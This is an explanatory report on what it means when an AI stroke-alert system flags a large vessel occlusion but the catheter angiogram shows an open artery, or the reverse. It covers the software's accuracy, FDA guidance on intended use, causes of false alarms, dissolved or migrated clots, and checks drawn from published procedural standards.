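# When an AI Alert and the Physician's Findings Disagree During an Interventional Procedure

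## How does an AI alert lead to a procedure, and where can the two disagree?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software to read emergency scans. When a scan may show something that needs urgent treatment, the software sends physicians an automatic notice called an AI alert. These alerts are common in stroke care. *VALIDATE* (Devlin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that thousands of hospitals worldwide have AI stroke platforms on mobile phones. An alert can lead to a procedure in which a physician, the operator, threads a catheter towards an artery in the patient's brain. Sometimes the operator then finds that an artery the software reported as blocked is open. A disagreement between the AI output and the physician's findings is called discordance.

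The blockage is a large vessel occlusion (LVO), the closure of one of the large arteries supplying the brain. LVO accounts for about 30% of ischemic strokes, which are caused by interrupted blood flow, according to *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*. The main treatment is thrombectomy, the removal of the clot through a catheter. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives thrombectomy a number needed to treat as low as 3, meaning that for every three patients treated, one benefits who otherwise would not. The benefit shrinks with delay, so stroke teams try to save minutes at every step, and any check on the software's output takes some of that time.

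### From the scanner to the artery

A patient with a suspected stroke goes first to the CT scanner. A plain scan shows whether the brain is bleeding, which would call for different treatment. Staff then inject contrast dye into a vein and scan again. This second scan, CT angiography (CTA), shows the arteries and is the one LVO software usually analyzes. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest a target of 25 minutes from arrival to the first brain images. They recommend CTA, or its magnetic resonance equivalent, for patients who may need thrombectomy.

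The hospital's system automatically forwards a copy of the CTA to the software. The steps that follow are public for ContaCT, Viz.ai's product and the first LVO alert software on the US market. Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology* (2018) reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision summary. The program filters out incomplete or technically poor scans, and checks that contrast has reached the brain and that no metal clips interfere with the image. It removes the skull from the image, aligns what remains and traces the large arteries. Then it measures how far the contrast extends along them, and sends an alert if the filled length is shorter than a fixed 60 mm. Because the program infers a blockage from missing contrast, a badly narrowed artery could plausibly produce the same measurement.

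The alert goes to a neurovascular specialist's phone with a link to a compressed preview of the scan, while the radiologist reads the scan as usual. In its press release on ContaCT, the FDA described the benefit as involving the specialist sooner than the usual process, in which a radiologist reads the scan and then calls. In 44 cases where the software had correctly flagged an LVO, the alert came an average of 7.3 minutes after the CTA, compared with 58.7 minutes by the usual process. That comparison leaves out misses and false alarms, so it shows the best case for speed.

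An alert can reach most of a treatment team before anyone has confirmed it. In *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow*, Soun, Zolyan and colleagues (2023) studied a competing product, RAPID LVO, at the University of California, Irvine. Radiologists, stroke neurologists and neurointerventionalists (the physicians who perform thrombectomy) could all open its result on a phone or in the hospital's image archive. In *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) describe a stroke center in Miami where the same app also connected emergency physicians and anesthesiologists.

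Someone then has to read the full scan, examine the patient and decide whether to treat. Besides the LVO, the team considers how severe the symptoms are, how long ago they began and how much brain tissue is already lost. If the team decides to treat, staff take the patient to the angiography suite. The operator punctures an artery, often at the groin, guides a catheter up towards the brain and injects contrast while taking X-ray images. These images, called a catheter angiogram or digital subtraction angiography (DSA), show how blood is flowing at that moment. If the clot is there, the operator removes it and takes more images to see whether flow has returned.

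The times below come from different hospitals, so they can't be added together to give one patient's total time. The angiography suite times come from *Engaging anaesthesia professionals as co-faculty in stroke thrombectomy simulation training*, which compares thrombectomy patients before and after a training program.

| Interval | Who sees what | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to scan | The stroke team sees the patient | Median 11 to 13 min (Soun and colleagues) |
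| CTA to alert | A specialist sees a notice and a compressed preview | Mean 7 min, correct alerts only (Innolitics) |
| Scan to radiology report | A radiologist sees the full images | Mean 22 min with the software, 31 min before it (Soun and colleagues) |
| CTA reading to puncture | The treating team sees the scan and the patient, and decides | Median 45 min with the software, 64 min before it (Akhter and colleagues) |
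| Arrival in the suite to puncture | Suite staff see the patient and prepare for the procedure | Median 15 to 20 min (*Engaging anaesthesia professionals*) |
| Puncture to restored flow | The operator sees the catheter angiogram | Median 53 to 55 min (*Engaging anaesthesia professionals*) |

How much time an alert saves depends on the hospital. In Miami, the median time from door to puncture fell from 109 minutes before the software to 75 after, though this was a before-and-after comparison and one author works for Viz.ai. In Irvine, it did not improve (97 minutes before, 101 after). Soun and colleagues suspect that their stroke team had little to gain because its members walk with the patient to the scanner and often read the CTA there before the alert comes. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* summarizes stronger evidence from a 2023 randomized trial in four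 stroke centers, where the software cut the time to puncture by 11.2 minutes. The trial found no statistically significant gain in patients' independence at 90 days, but its confidence interval was too wide to rule out a real benefit or a real harm. If an alert saves about ten minutes, a check that takes two or three still leaves most of the gain.

### How far to trust a positive alert

Sensitivity is the share of patients with an LVO whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without an LVO whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, which makes it the most relevant measure for a physician who has just received one.

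PPV depends heavily on how common LVO is among the patients scanned. In Irvine, 47 of 321 patients had one. With a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 85%, the software would correctly flag about 45 of those 47 and falsely flag about 41 of the 274 patients without an LVO. Soun and colleagues reported a PPV of 53%, so nearly half of the alerts were false even though the software missed few LVOs.

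### Why the FDA sent a reminder

US regulation classifies LVO software as radiological computer-aided triage and notification software (CADt), or triage software for short. It flags a scan so that someone reads it earlier. It does not make a diagnosis or remove any scan from the radiologist's queue.

When the FDA authorized ContaCT in 2018, it considered both false alarms and missed cases. After a false alarm, the specialist would preview the images, examine them on a diagnostic system and disregard the case. The agency accepted that this would take a little of the specialist's time but concluded that it would not affect the patient. If the software missed a case, it would send no alert, and a physician would find the case during the ordinary reading. Both conclusions depend on a physician reading the full scan before anyone acts on it.

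Four years later the agency had grounds to doubt that physicians were using the software this way. In April 2022 it sent health care providers a letter, FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), because information from real-world use suggested that they might not know what the software was for. The FDA's main points were these:

- The software only flags scans with suspected findings, and providers should never use it in place of an imaging physician's interpretation.
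- It cannot rule out an LVO. A patient whose scan it does not flag may still have one.
- Providers should not rely on it for any diagnostic decision.
- Each product covers particular arteries, and providers should know which.

The FDA warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death, but it gave no count of cases. It was mostly concerned with delayed or missed diagnoses, where a team takes the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. It did not discuss the opposite error, a needless procedure after a false alarm, although its advice about diagnostic decisions also applies there. In July 2023 the FDA updated the letter to add a newly published study of real-world performance, but left the recommendations unchanged.

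FDA (2026) set the same limits in March 2026 when it cleared Annalise Enterprise, which flags signs of stroke damage on plain CT. Clinicians are not to base decisions on its results alone or assume that no alert means no stroke.

In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, Vivek Bansal, a neuroradiologist at the practice Radiology Partners, attributed over-reliance to severe time pressure on well-meaning teams. Tracing small arteries means scrolling up and down through the slices of a scan, one vessel at a time, which is hard to do on a smartphone in a bright room. Bansal added that the specialists who treat strokes know the brain's arteries well and study their own angiograms closely, but may not examine the CT images with the same care. This is one physician's opinion, but it fits the workflow, in which the phone delivers the alert and the preview together.

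### Three kinds of disagreement

**The alert is positive and the angiogram is clear.** The operator has punctured an artery to remove a clot and finds none. Either the alert was a false alarm and there was never a blockage, or a blockage was present at the time of the CTA and the vessel has since reopened (recanalization). The angiogram can look the same in both cases, but only the second patient has had an LVO.

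**The software gives no alert, but the physician finds a blockage.** Sometimes the software has failed, and in other cases it wasn't designed to check that artery. RAPID LVO covers the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery (M1). When Soun and colleagues scored its performance, they counted the absence of an alert for a blockage elsewhere as a correct negative. That is a fair way to score the software, but it means a correct negative doesn't rule out a blocked artery. Aidoc's BriefCase covers more arteries, including the basilar artery and several smaller branches, so the same blockage can trigger an alert at one hospital and not at another.

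The software can also miss blockages in vessels it is meant to cover. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites a multicenter evaluation in which sensitivity was over 87% for blockages in M1 but only 69% for those in M2, the next segment. In *CATalyze-AI*, a study of a network of hospitals that refer patients for thrombectomy, the software rated the CTAs of 54 patients as unlikely to show an LVO. Fourteen of those patients went on to have a thrombectomy, which they would have missed if their teams had relied on the rating.

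**Software that guides a procedure can conflict with what the operator sees.** Some programs work during the intervention, for example by showing where the tip of an instrument is. An alert and an angiogram come from different times, so they may differ because the patient has changed. Guidance software is meant to show the present, so if it conflicts with the operator's view of the same spot, at least one of them is wrong. The operator has to work out which while an instrument is inside the patient.

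### Where a human reading can drop out

A false alarm is easiest to catch during the full reading of the CTA, but several ordinary features of stroke care can interfere with that reading.

Arun Talkad, director of stroke care at the Illinois hospital group OSF HealthCare, told NPR Illinois (*OSF expands AI use to assess strokes*) that neurologists often look at the images themselves rather than wait for a radiologist. Results may reach his phone before the patient is back from the scanner, and he considers the resolution good enough to read there. The FDA-cleared indications for Rapid NCCT Stroke, a plain-CT product from the same manufacturer, take a narrower view of phone images. They describe the compressed previews as informational only and make clinicians responsible for reviewing the full images. A neurologist who reads a scan on a phone is therefore reviewing it under the conditions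 that worried Bansal.

The radiologist's report may also come too late to matter. Soun and colleagues note that the stroke team may act on its own reading and clinical suspicion without waiting for the report. Even a prompt report may not be independent of the alert. After the software was introduced in Irvine, the average time residents took to report an LVO-positive scan fell from 31 minutes to 7, while attending neuroradiologists' times did not change significantly. Soun and colleagues suggest that less experienced readers may have relied on the tool.

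Some researchers want alerts to come earlier still. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* proposes an alert from the plain scan, so that staff can prepare the angiography suite while the patient is still having the CTA. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion*, say such software could serve as an early escalation signal with a human in the loop. Preparing a room is easy to undo, but a team that has already assembled may treat the CTA as a formality.

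The gap between scan and procedure is longer for transferred patients. A small hospital scans the patient and sends them to a thrombectomy center, which may take them straight to the procedure suite. In a weak recommendation, Prabhakaran and colleagues allow this without repeat brain imaging unless the patient's condition has changed or the transfer was delayed. In a retrospective study they cite of 1,140 transferred patients, the direct route cut the time from arrival to puncture from 60 minutes to 34. However, it also means that nobody looks at the artery again until the catheter is in it.

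A few centers skip the CTA for patients whom ambulance crews strongly suspect of having an LVO. In a single-center randomized trial of 174 patients, this cut door-to-puncture time from 42 minutes to 18 and improved outcomes. Without a CTA, there is no CTA alert for the physician to disagree with, and the team accepts in advance that some angiograms will show no blockage.

A false alarm caught before the arterial puncture takes a few minutes of a specialist's time and may lead to an unnecessary transfer, which takes the patient away from family and fills a bed at the referral center. If it is caught after the puncture, the patient has also had a catheter in the arteries that feed the brain, and the suite has been unavailable to anyone else. *Engaging anaesthesia professionals as co-faculty in stroke thrombectomy simulation training* reports interventional complications in 20% of thrombectomy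 patients before the training program and 11% after it, a difference that chance could explain. Those figures cover the whole procedure, so they probably overstate the risk when the operator stops after the first angiogram. The same patients spent a median of 15 to 20 minutes in the suite before the puncture, long enough for a second physician to open the full CTA on a workstation.

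## When the angiogram shows no blockage, was the alert wrong?

The alert was not necessarily wrong. By the time the operator injects contrast, the CTA that triggered the alert is often an hour old, and older still if the patient came from another hospital. In that time, the clot can dissolve, or break loose and lodge in a smaller branch. It may also still be in place, but the operator may have missed it by not imaging every relevant artery or by misreading the images.

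The patient's care depends on which explanation is right. If a clot has dissolved, the team still has to find out where it came from. If the alert was false, the patient may have had a smaller stroke, or may have another illness that nobody has looked for yet. A hospital that counts the software's errors also needs to know which explanation is right. A full reading of the original CTA can usually settle the question, and knowing how often each explanation is correct gives the operator an idea of what that reading is likely to show.

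### How often the software raises a false alarm

The newest direct comparison, from a stroke center in South Korea, is *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), which ran both products on the CTAs of 176 patients with suspected stroke. Two neuroradiologists who had not seen either program's output agreed that 53 of the patients had an LVO. Each program found 44 of the 53. Rapid also flagged 13 patients who had no LVO and JLK flagged 5, which gives PPVs of 77% and 90%. The difference in overall accuracy could have been due to chance. JLK employs some of the authors, and the neuroradiologists used blood-flow maps from another JLK program to help confirm blockages, so the comparison was not wholly independent.

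*A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package* (Yum, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a PPV of 75% for JLK's software, tested on 796 patients at six Korean hospitals. Some of its authors work for JLK too. The study enrolled only patients admitted with a stroke or a transient ischemic attack, a brief episode whose symptoms clear up by themselves. In an emergency department, the software also analyzes scans of people whose symptoms turn out to have another cause, and any of those scans can trigger a false alarm.

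The scans in three older studies were closer to those seen in routine practice. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* (Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues, 2022) followed Viz for a year across a hospital network based in Charlotte, North Carolina. *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (Schlossman, Ro and colleagues, 2022) compared Rapid with CINA, from the French company Avicenna.AI, at the same Irvine hospital that Soun and colleagues studied. A co-founder of Avicenna.AI co-wrote the paper. *Diagnostic accuracy of a decision-support software* (Andralojc, Kim and Edwards, 2023) checked the first 300 usable scans after the Royal Cornwall Hospital in England started using Brainomix's e-CTA.

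| Software | Study | Patients with an LVO | Correct alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLK | Ha and colleagues | 53 of 176 (30%) | 44 of 49 | 90% |
| Rapid | Ha and colleagues | 53 of 176 (30%) | 44 of 57 | 77% |
| JLK | Yum and colleagues | 193 of 796 (24%) | 173 of 231 | 75% |
| Brainomix | Andralojc and colleagues | 21 of 300 (7%) | 18 of 52 | 35% |
| Viz | Karamchandani and colleagues | 220 of 3,851 (6%) | 172 of 281 | 61% |
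| Rapid | Schlossman and colleagues | 29 of 253 (11%) | 26 of 58 | 45% |
| CINA | Schlossman and colleagues | 29 of 253 (11%) | 22 of 26 | 85% |

Rapid's PPV was 45% in Irvine and 77% in Korea, although its specificity was similar (86% and 89%). The main difference between the two groups was the proportion of patients who had an LVO.

The Cornwall figures show how large this effect can be. Of the 300 patients, 21 had an LVO, and the software flagged 18 of them, a sensitivity of 86%. It also flagged 34 of the 279 patients who did not have one, or 12%. That makes 52 alerts, of which 18 were right, so the PPV was 35%. Now suppose that the same software reads 300 scans from a group in which half the patients have an LVO. It would flag 86% of 150 patients correctly, which is 129, and 12% of the other 150 wrongly, which is 18. The PPV would be 129 out of 147, or about 88%, with no change in the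 software at all. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here means the share of scanned patients who have an LVO, and it depends partly on the hospital's scanning practices. Andralojc and colleagues point out that a hospital that scans patients before a senior physician has seen them will scan more people with normal arteries. This lowers the software's PPV.

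Specificity also affects PPV. Viz reached a PPV of 61% in Charlotte, even though LVO was slightly rarer there than in Cornwall, because it wrongly flagged only 3% of patients without an LVO.

### Why published figures can mislead

An earlier study of e-CTA, which its developer helped to produce, reported a PPV of 96% and a specificity of 96%, but 160 of its 301 patients had an LVO. If the software had been that specific in Cornwall, it would have raised about 11 false alarms instead of 34, and the PPV would have been about 62%. The rarity of LVO in Cornwall therefore accounts for much of the gap between 96% and 35%, and lower specificity accounts for the rest. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Triage* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) also compared the performance of LVO triage software in practice with the manufacturers' figures.

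Reviews of the field are a poor guide to the PPV at any one hospital. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (Susanti, Cuandra and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. Those rates would give a PPV of about 57% in Cornwall and 95% in a group where half the patients had an LVO. Specificity in the underlying studies ranged from 76% to over 98%. One entry looks doubtful, because the meta-analysis lists a sensitivity of 76% for an early validation of CINA, while Schlossman and colleagues give 98% for the same study. The scoping review *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* reports similarly wide ranges and notes that they mix independent studies with ones that vendors started. According to *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, false alerts occur in "up to 20%–30%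 of cases", but the review does not make clear whether "cases" means alerts or scans. If 20% of scans produced a false alert in a hospital like Cornwall's, false alerts would outnumber correct ones by more than three to one.

The PPV also depends on the alert threshold, so a hospital that gets fewer false alarms than another may just be missing more clots. Rapid estimates how much contrast fills the arteries on one side of the brain as a percentage of the other side. Ha and colleagues counted a scan as positive if the figure was below 60%. With a cutoff of 80%, the program would have found 91% of the LVOs but raised about 23 false alarms instead of 13, for a PPV of roughly 67%. With a cutoff of 45%, nearly every alert would have been correct, but the program would have missed a quarter of the LVOs.

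Researchers also differ over what counts as a false alarm. In their main analysis, Karamchandani and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if the blockage was in the internal carotid artery or M1. By that rule Viz raised 109 false alarms, but 45 of those patients had a clot at the start of M2. Counting those alerts as correct raises the PPV from 61% to 77%. An operator who took one of the 45 patients to the angiography suite would find M1 open and a clot just beyond it, and might well remove it. It is fair to call that alert false when testing the product against its stated purpose, but the label makes little sense for a patient who has a clot.

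Old blockages distort the count in the other direction. Some people have an artery that closed months or years ago, and other vessels now carry the blood it used to supply. JLK's software scores each scan from 0 to 100, and Yum and colleagues found a median of 99.1 for old blockages and 99.8 for new ones, so the score doesn't help tell them apart. Ha and colleagues classed 4 of their 53 LVOs as old. An alert for such a patient counts as correct, and the angiogram would show the blockage, but the blockage is not the cause of the new symptoms.

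### What sets off a false alarm

The commonest cause that researchers have identified is a change in the width of an artery. Schlossman and colleagues had neuroradiologists examine each of the software's errors and suggest a reason. For Rapid's 32 false alarms they gave these:

- a change in width, such as a narrowing or an aneurysm (a bulge in the artery wall): 15
- contrast timing, where the scanner takes its pictures too early or too late to catch the dye in the arteries: 6
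- swelling or a mass that pushes the arteries out of place: 3
- bone that the software failed to remove from the image: 3
- a natural difference between the left and right middle cerebral arteries: 2
- movement by the patient: 1
- moyamoya, a disease that slowly closes the arteries at the base of the brain: 1
- no reason found: 1

All four of CINA's false alarms involved a change in width.

Most of these causes arise because Rapid compares the two sides of the brain, so anything that leaves less contrast on one side can look like a blockage. CINA and JLK use neural networks, which learn from example scans instead of following a fixed rule, but they still have this problem. JLK's median score for patients with a narrowed middle cerebral artery was 15, but Yum and colleagues report that a quarter of those patients scored 77 or more, above the alert threshold of 50. Ha and colleagues suspect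 that the network has learned to rely on the same loss of contrast that Rapid measures.

Ha and colleagues reviewed Rapid's 13 false alarms and attributed 5 to conditions that resemble an LVO, mainly severe narrowing, and 3 to technical faults. They could not explain the other 5. Both programs flagged two patients, a 77-year-old man with moderate narrowing of M1 and a 63-year-old man with a small bleed near the brainstem and no narrowed artery. In Charlotte, the most common reasons for false alarms were poor scan quality, errors in tracing the vessels, and narrowing. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* also lists calcified emboli, hardened fragments lodged in an artery.

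Narrowed brain arteries are more common in East Asian populations, so a hospital that serves many such patients should expect more false alarms from this cause. False alarms are also more likely in any patient with a known narrowing.

The evidence on contrast timing is mixed. Poor timing accounted for nearly a fifth of Rapid's false alarms in Irvine. In Cornwall, Andralojc and colleagues found that e-CTA was wrong on 11% of scans with ideal timing and 13% of the others, a difference well within what chance could produce. The studies tested different products, and the Cornwall study included only 37 software errors, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The Irvine figure depends on neuroradiologists judging the cause after they knew that the software was wrong. The Schlossman and Yum studies also excluded scans of very poor quality, so their results probably understate how often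 poor timing and movement cause trouble in practice.

What the operator sees on the angiogram depends on what caused the false alarm. An artery that was narrow on the CTA will normally still be narrow on the angiogram. The operator finds no clot but does find the narrowing that triggered the alert, which may also explain the patient's symptoms. Bad timing, movement or a stray piece of bone affects only the CTA, so the artery looks normal on the angiogram. If the alert was false and the angiogram is entirely normal, the most likely explanation is a poor-quality CTA.

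### Clots that dissolve before the angiogram

Operators also find open arteries when no AI is involved. *Assessing Predictive Factors for Thrombectomy Necessity in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Lewis, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 407 patients whom two Pennsylvania stroke centers accepted from other hospitals between 2015 and 2020, planning to take them directly to the angiography suite. Stroke physicians had assessed the patients by video and identified the blockages without AI. Fifty-two of the 407 (13%) did not have a thrombectomy.

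The study, published in May 2026, gives two different breakdowns of the 52 patients. According to the abstract, 12 had improved so much on arrival that they needed no intervention, and 40 had an angiogram that showed open arteries or a clot that had moved too far. According to the discussion, 9 had no angiogram and 43 had one, and improvement was the reason for stopping in 3 of those 43 (7%). The abstract may have counted those 3 among the 12 who had improved, which would reconcile the numbers, but Lewis and colleagues do not say so.

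According to the discussion's figures, 43 of the 398 patients who had an angiogram (11%) had no further procedure. About 21 of the 43 had a blockage in a more distant branch, 16 had fully open arteries, and three had a clot that only partly blocked the vessel. These patients were often still very ill, with an average arrival score of 14 on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), which runs from 0 to 42 and rises with severity. Severe symptoms therefore don't prove that a large artery is still blocked.

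For many patients, the clots had probably dissolved or moved on the way. Of the 52 patients who had no thrombectomy, 81% had received a clot-dissolving drug at the first hospital, compared with about 40% of those who had one. But only 53% of the 43 had undergone a CTA before the transfer, although the protocol called for an LVO. The other 20 or so had no earlier image of the artery to compare with the angiogram, and some of them may never have had an LVO. Patients with an LVO on CTA at the first hospital had more than five times the odds of having a thrombectomy. The angiogram would show an open artery whether a clot had dissolved or the suspicion of an LVO had been mistaken, and this study can't fully separate the two.

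Two other groups of transferred patients give a better idea of how often clots clear, because hospitals scanned them again on arrival. *Predictors of Futile Inter-Hospital Transfer for Endovascular Thrombectomy* (Patil, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) covers 326 patients whom other hospitals sent to a center in Hamilton, Canada, which repeated the brain imaging for all of them. The center did not treat 85 of these patients. In 38 of the 85, or about 12% of all transfers, the clot had fully or partly dissolved or had moved to a more distant branch.

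The 12% could be somewhat low. Patil and colleagues gave one main reason for each untreated patient and acknowledge that some may have had several. A few of the 15 patients they listed under mild symptoms may also have had a reopened artery. The ambulance journeys in this region took less than an hour, so the figure may not hold where patients travel further.

*Early recanalization in large-vessel occlusion stroke patients transferred for endovascular treatment* (Arrarte Terreros, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2021) reports a much higher rate in Amsterdam, where the clot had dissolved in 48 of 149 patients, or 32%. However, the hospital had rescanned only a quarter of the 677 patients transferred to it. About half of those were rescanned because they had improved, which is what happens when an artery reopens. If none of the patients who weren't rescanned had a dissolved clot, the rate among all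 the transfers would be about 7%. The true rate for Amsterdam lies between 7% and 32%, and the Hamilton result suggests that it is nearer the lower end.

Clot-dissolving drugs account for most of these cases. In Hamilton, 34 of the 38 patients whose clot had cleared or moved had received one. Those 34 were 17% of all patients in the group who were given the drug. In Pennsylvania, of 184 patients who received the drug, 11 had a fully open artery on later imaging and 19 had a more distant blockage, a total of 16%. Arrarte Terreros and colleagues cite a systematic review of 26 studies that found a 33% recanalization rate after these drugs. Differences in patient selection, the timing of the second scan and the definition of recanalization could all contribute to the gap. Clots can also dissolve without treatment. In Amsterdam this happened in 6 of the 28 rescanned patients who had not received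 the drug, though the same selection problem applies to them.

How often a clot dissolves depends heavily on its position. The artery had reopened in none of the 27 rescanned Amsterdam patients with a blocked internal carotid, compared with 31 of 88 with a clot in M1 and 17 of 34 with one in M2. The clots that dissolved were shorter, with a median length of 17 mm against 27 mm for those that did not. Lewis and colleagues cite a separate study of patients who received clot-dissolving drugs, in which the artery reopened in 4% of blockages at the top of the carotid and 31% of those in M2. A dissolved clot is therefore a less convincing explanation for a clear angiogram when the software reported a carotid blockage than when it reported one in M2.

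Improvement in the patient's condition can also suggest that the clot has dissolved. In Amsterdam, patients whose clot had dissolved improved by a median of 5 points on the NIHSS between the two hospitals, while the others got worse by 3. In Pennsylvania, patients who improved by at least 5 points had about 60% lower odds of thrombectomy. Lewis and colleagues combined this improvement with four other factors to predict who would need the procedure. When their model predicted that a patient would not have a thrombectomy, it was right only 65% of the time, which is too unreliable to replace imaging the artery.

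A second scan predicted the angiogram findings much better. Arrarte Terreros and colleagues found that no clot still present on the repeat CT had completely dissolved by the first angiogram. The group was small, but the result suggests that most clots that clear early do so before the patient arrives. Operators at hospitals that skip the second scan can therefore expect to see more open arteries.

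### Clots that move to a smaller branch

After an alert, a clot in the main artery can shrink or break up, and blood flow can then carry what remains into a narrower vessel. In that case, the operator finds the reported segment open, but the alert was correct when the software sent it, and the patient still has a blockage.

In 11 of the 101 rescanned Amsterdam patients whose clot had not dissolved, the clot had moved further along, and in one patient a clot had appeared in a different artery's territory. The records did not give the location for another 41, so more clots may have moved. On the angiogram, four patients had a clot that was too far along for thrombectomy. Among the Pennsylvania patients whose procedure ended with the angiogram, more had distant blockages than fully open arteries.

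A clot found in M2 may have been there all along, though, and the 45 patients in Charlotte with M2 clots show that software can raise an alert for one. The angiogram would look much the same whether or not the clot had moved, so someone has to check the CTA to see where the contrast stopped. If it stopped in M1 on the CTA but in M2 on the angiogram, the clot has moved. If it stopped in M2 on both, the software detected a real blockage but reported the wrong location.

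### Angiograms that miss a clot

An angiogram shows only the arteries that the injected contrast reaches. An injection into one carotid artery may leave the other side and the back of the brain largely unseen, so an incomplete series of injections can look normal even when a vessel that received no contrast is blocked. A blocked small branch is easy to overlook even in a complete series, because it may leave no visible stump and the operator has to notice that one vessel is missing among many similar ones.

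None of the transfer studies measures how often this happens. Lewis and colleagues took the angiogram results from the operators' notes, and two authors reviewed the images when a note was incomplete or ambiguous. They do not report how many they checked or how often they changed the result, so the cohort provides no error rate. If an operator missed a blockage but wrote a complete and clear note, the artery would have been recorded as open.

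More is known about errors in reading CTAs. In Amsterdam, 4 of the 169 patients with a repeat scan had never had an LVO. A radiologist at the first hospital had misread their CTAs. In Cornwall, the software and the radiologist disagreed on 43 scans, and a specialist who reviewed them agreed with the software on 6. The radiologist had missed an LVO in 4 of those and reported one that wasn't there in the other 2. The specialist did not review scans on which the software and the radiologist agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have gone unnoticed.

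The registry study *Endovascular thrombectomy for subterminal internal carotid artery occlusions* checked the original CTA reports of patients who had a thrombectomy. When the blockage was at the top of the internal carotid artery, about a third of the reports placed it in M1 instead. When it was slightly lower, 16 of 42 reports did not mention the blockage inside the skull. These were difficult cases, and general radiologists or residents had written most of the reports.

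These figures do not apply to the catheter angiogram, which shows each artery more sharply and is read by a specialist. They do affect the earlier counts of false alarms, because most accuracy studies treat a radiologist's reading as the truth, so a few of the alerts scored as false were probably correct. A physician can also confirm a false alarm, so a patient can reach the suite without a blockage even though the software and a human reader both reported one.

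### What a clear angiogram most likely means

The ratio of false alarms to dissolved clots depends heavily on what happens before the patient reaches the suite. The following example uses round, illustrative numbers that do not come from any one hospital.

Suppose 100 patients go from an alert to an angiogram without anyone reading the full CTA. Eighty of the alerts are true, but 10% of those clots, or 8, dissolve before the angiogram. The operator will find 28 clear angiograms, 20 from false alarms and 8 from dissolved clots. In this example, the alert was wrong in about 71% of the cases with a clear angiogram.

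Now suppose that a physician reads each CTA first and stops most of the false alarms, so that 97 of every 100 patients who reach the suite did have an LVO. About 10 of those 97 clots dissolve before the angiogram, and the other 3 patients never had a clot. About 13 angiograms are therefore clear, and only 3 of them, just under a quarter, come from false alarms. The software is as accurate as before, but the physician has caught most of its false alarms before the operator could see them.

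The calculation works for any pair of rates. If *p* is the share of patients in the suite who truly had an LVO on the CTA, and *r* is the share of those clots that dissolve, then:

Share of clear angiograms that are false alarms = (1 − *p*) ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *r*]

If *p* stays at 97% and *r* rises to 30%, the share of clear angiograms that follow false alarms falls to about 9%. *r* might be that high in patients with small clots who received a clot-dissolving drug and then had a long journey. It might be only 2% in patients who go to the suite soon after the scan without having had the drug, and then about 61% of clear angiograms follow false alarms. An operator who finds an open artery 40 minutes after the CTA therefore has more reason to doubt the alert than one who finds it three hours later.

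The example leaves out clots that have moved and clots that the angiogram missed. Counting them would further lower the share of false alarms. The example also assumes that the physician never turns away a patient with a real LVO, which is unlikely given the reading errors above.

The accuracy studies count every alert, including the many that physicians dismiss within minutes, so relying on their PPVs would overstate how often a patient in the angiography suite is there because of a false alarm. The transfer studies follow patients into the suite, but physicians had already identified those patients' blockages. *CATalyze-AI* comes closest to combining the two approaches, reporting that 36 of the 54 patients with a positive AI reading of their CTA had a thrombectomy. The other 18 may have had false alarms, dissolved clots or blockages that the team decided not to treat, but the published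 totals do not distinguish among these possibilities.

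## What should the operator check before going on or stopping?

An operator who finds an open artery has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether the alert was false, the clot dissolved or the angiogram missed it. A few minutes of checking helps the operator avoid pushing a device through a healthy artery because of the alert, or stopping after the first angiogram while a clot still blocks an artery that nobody has injected with contrast.

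No stroke, neurointerventional or interventional radiology society appears to have published a protocol for when an angiogram contradicts an AI alert. The April 2026 guidance on catheter angiograms from the Society of NeuroInterventional Surgery (SNIS), *Diagnostic cerebral angiography* (Schirmer, Baker and colleagues, 2026), makes 14 recommendations, none of them about AI alerts.

General standards address many of the same points, though. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–ASNR–SIR–SNIS Practice Parameter for the Performance of Diagnostic Cervicocerebral Catheter Angiography* describes how to perform and document an angiogram of the neck and brain. AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Framework for Mitigating Risk in Interventional Radiology* (2017), from a patient safety organization tied to Harvard's medical institutions, covers pauses, briefings and handoffs. The sequence below combines these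 standards with inferences about how they apply when the angiogram contradicts an alert.

| Check | What published standards support | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hold devices short of the suspected site | A "stop and re-evaluate" step at critical points (AMC PSO) | An unexpected open artery counts as a critical point |
| Confirm the patient, side and scan time | A time-out before the procedure, and a record of earlier imaging (American College of Radiology) | The team repeats the check during the procedure |
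| Open the original CTA | Reading the angiogram together with earlier scans (American College of Radiology) | Someone does this before the operator goes on or leaves |
| Complete the angiogram | Selective injections, and an examination fitted to the clinical question (American College of Radiology; Schirmer and colleagues) | Which arteries to add, and when to repeat a run |
| Re-examine the patient | Periodic neurological checks during the procedure (American College of Radiology) | How to allow for sedation |
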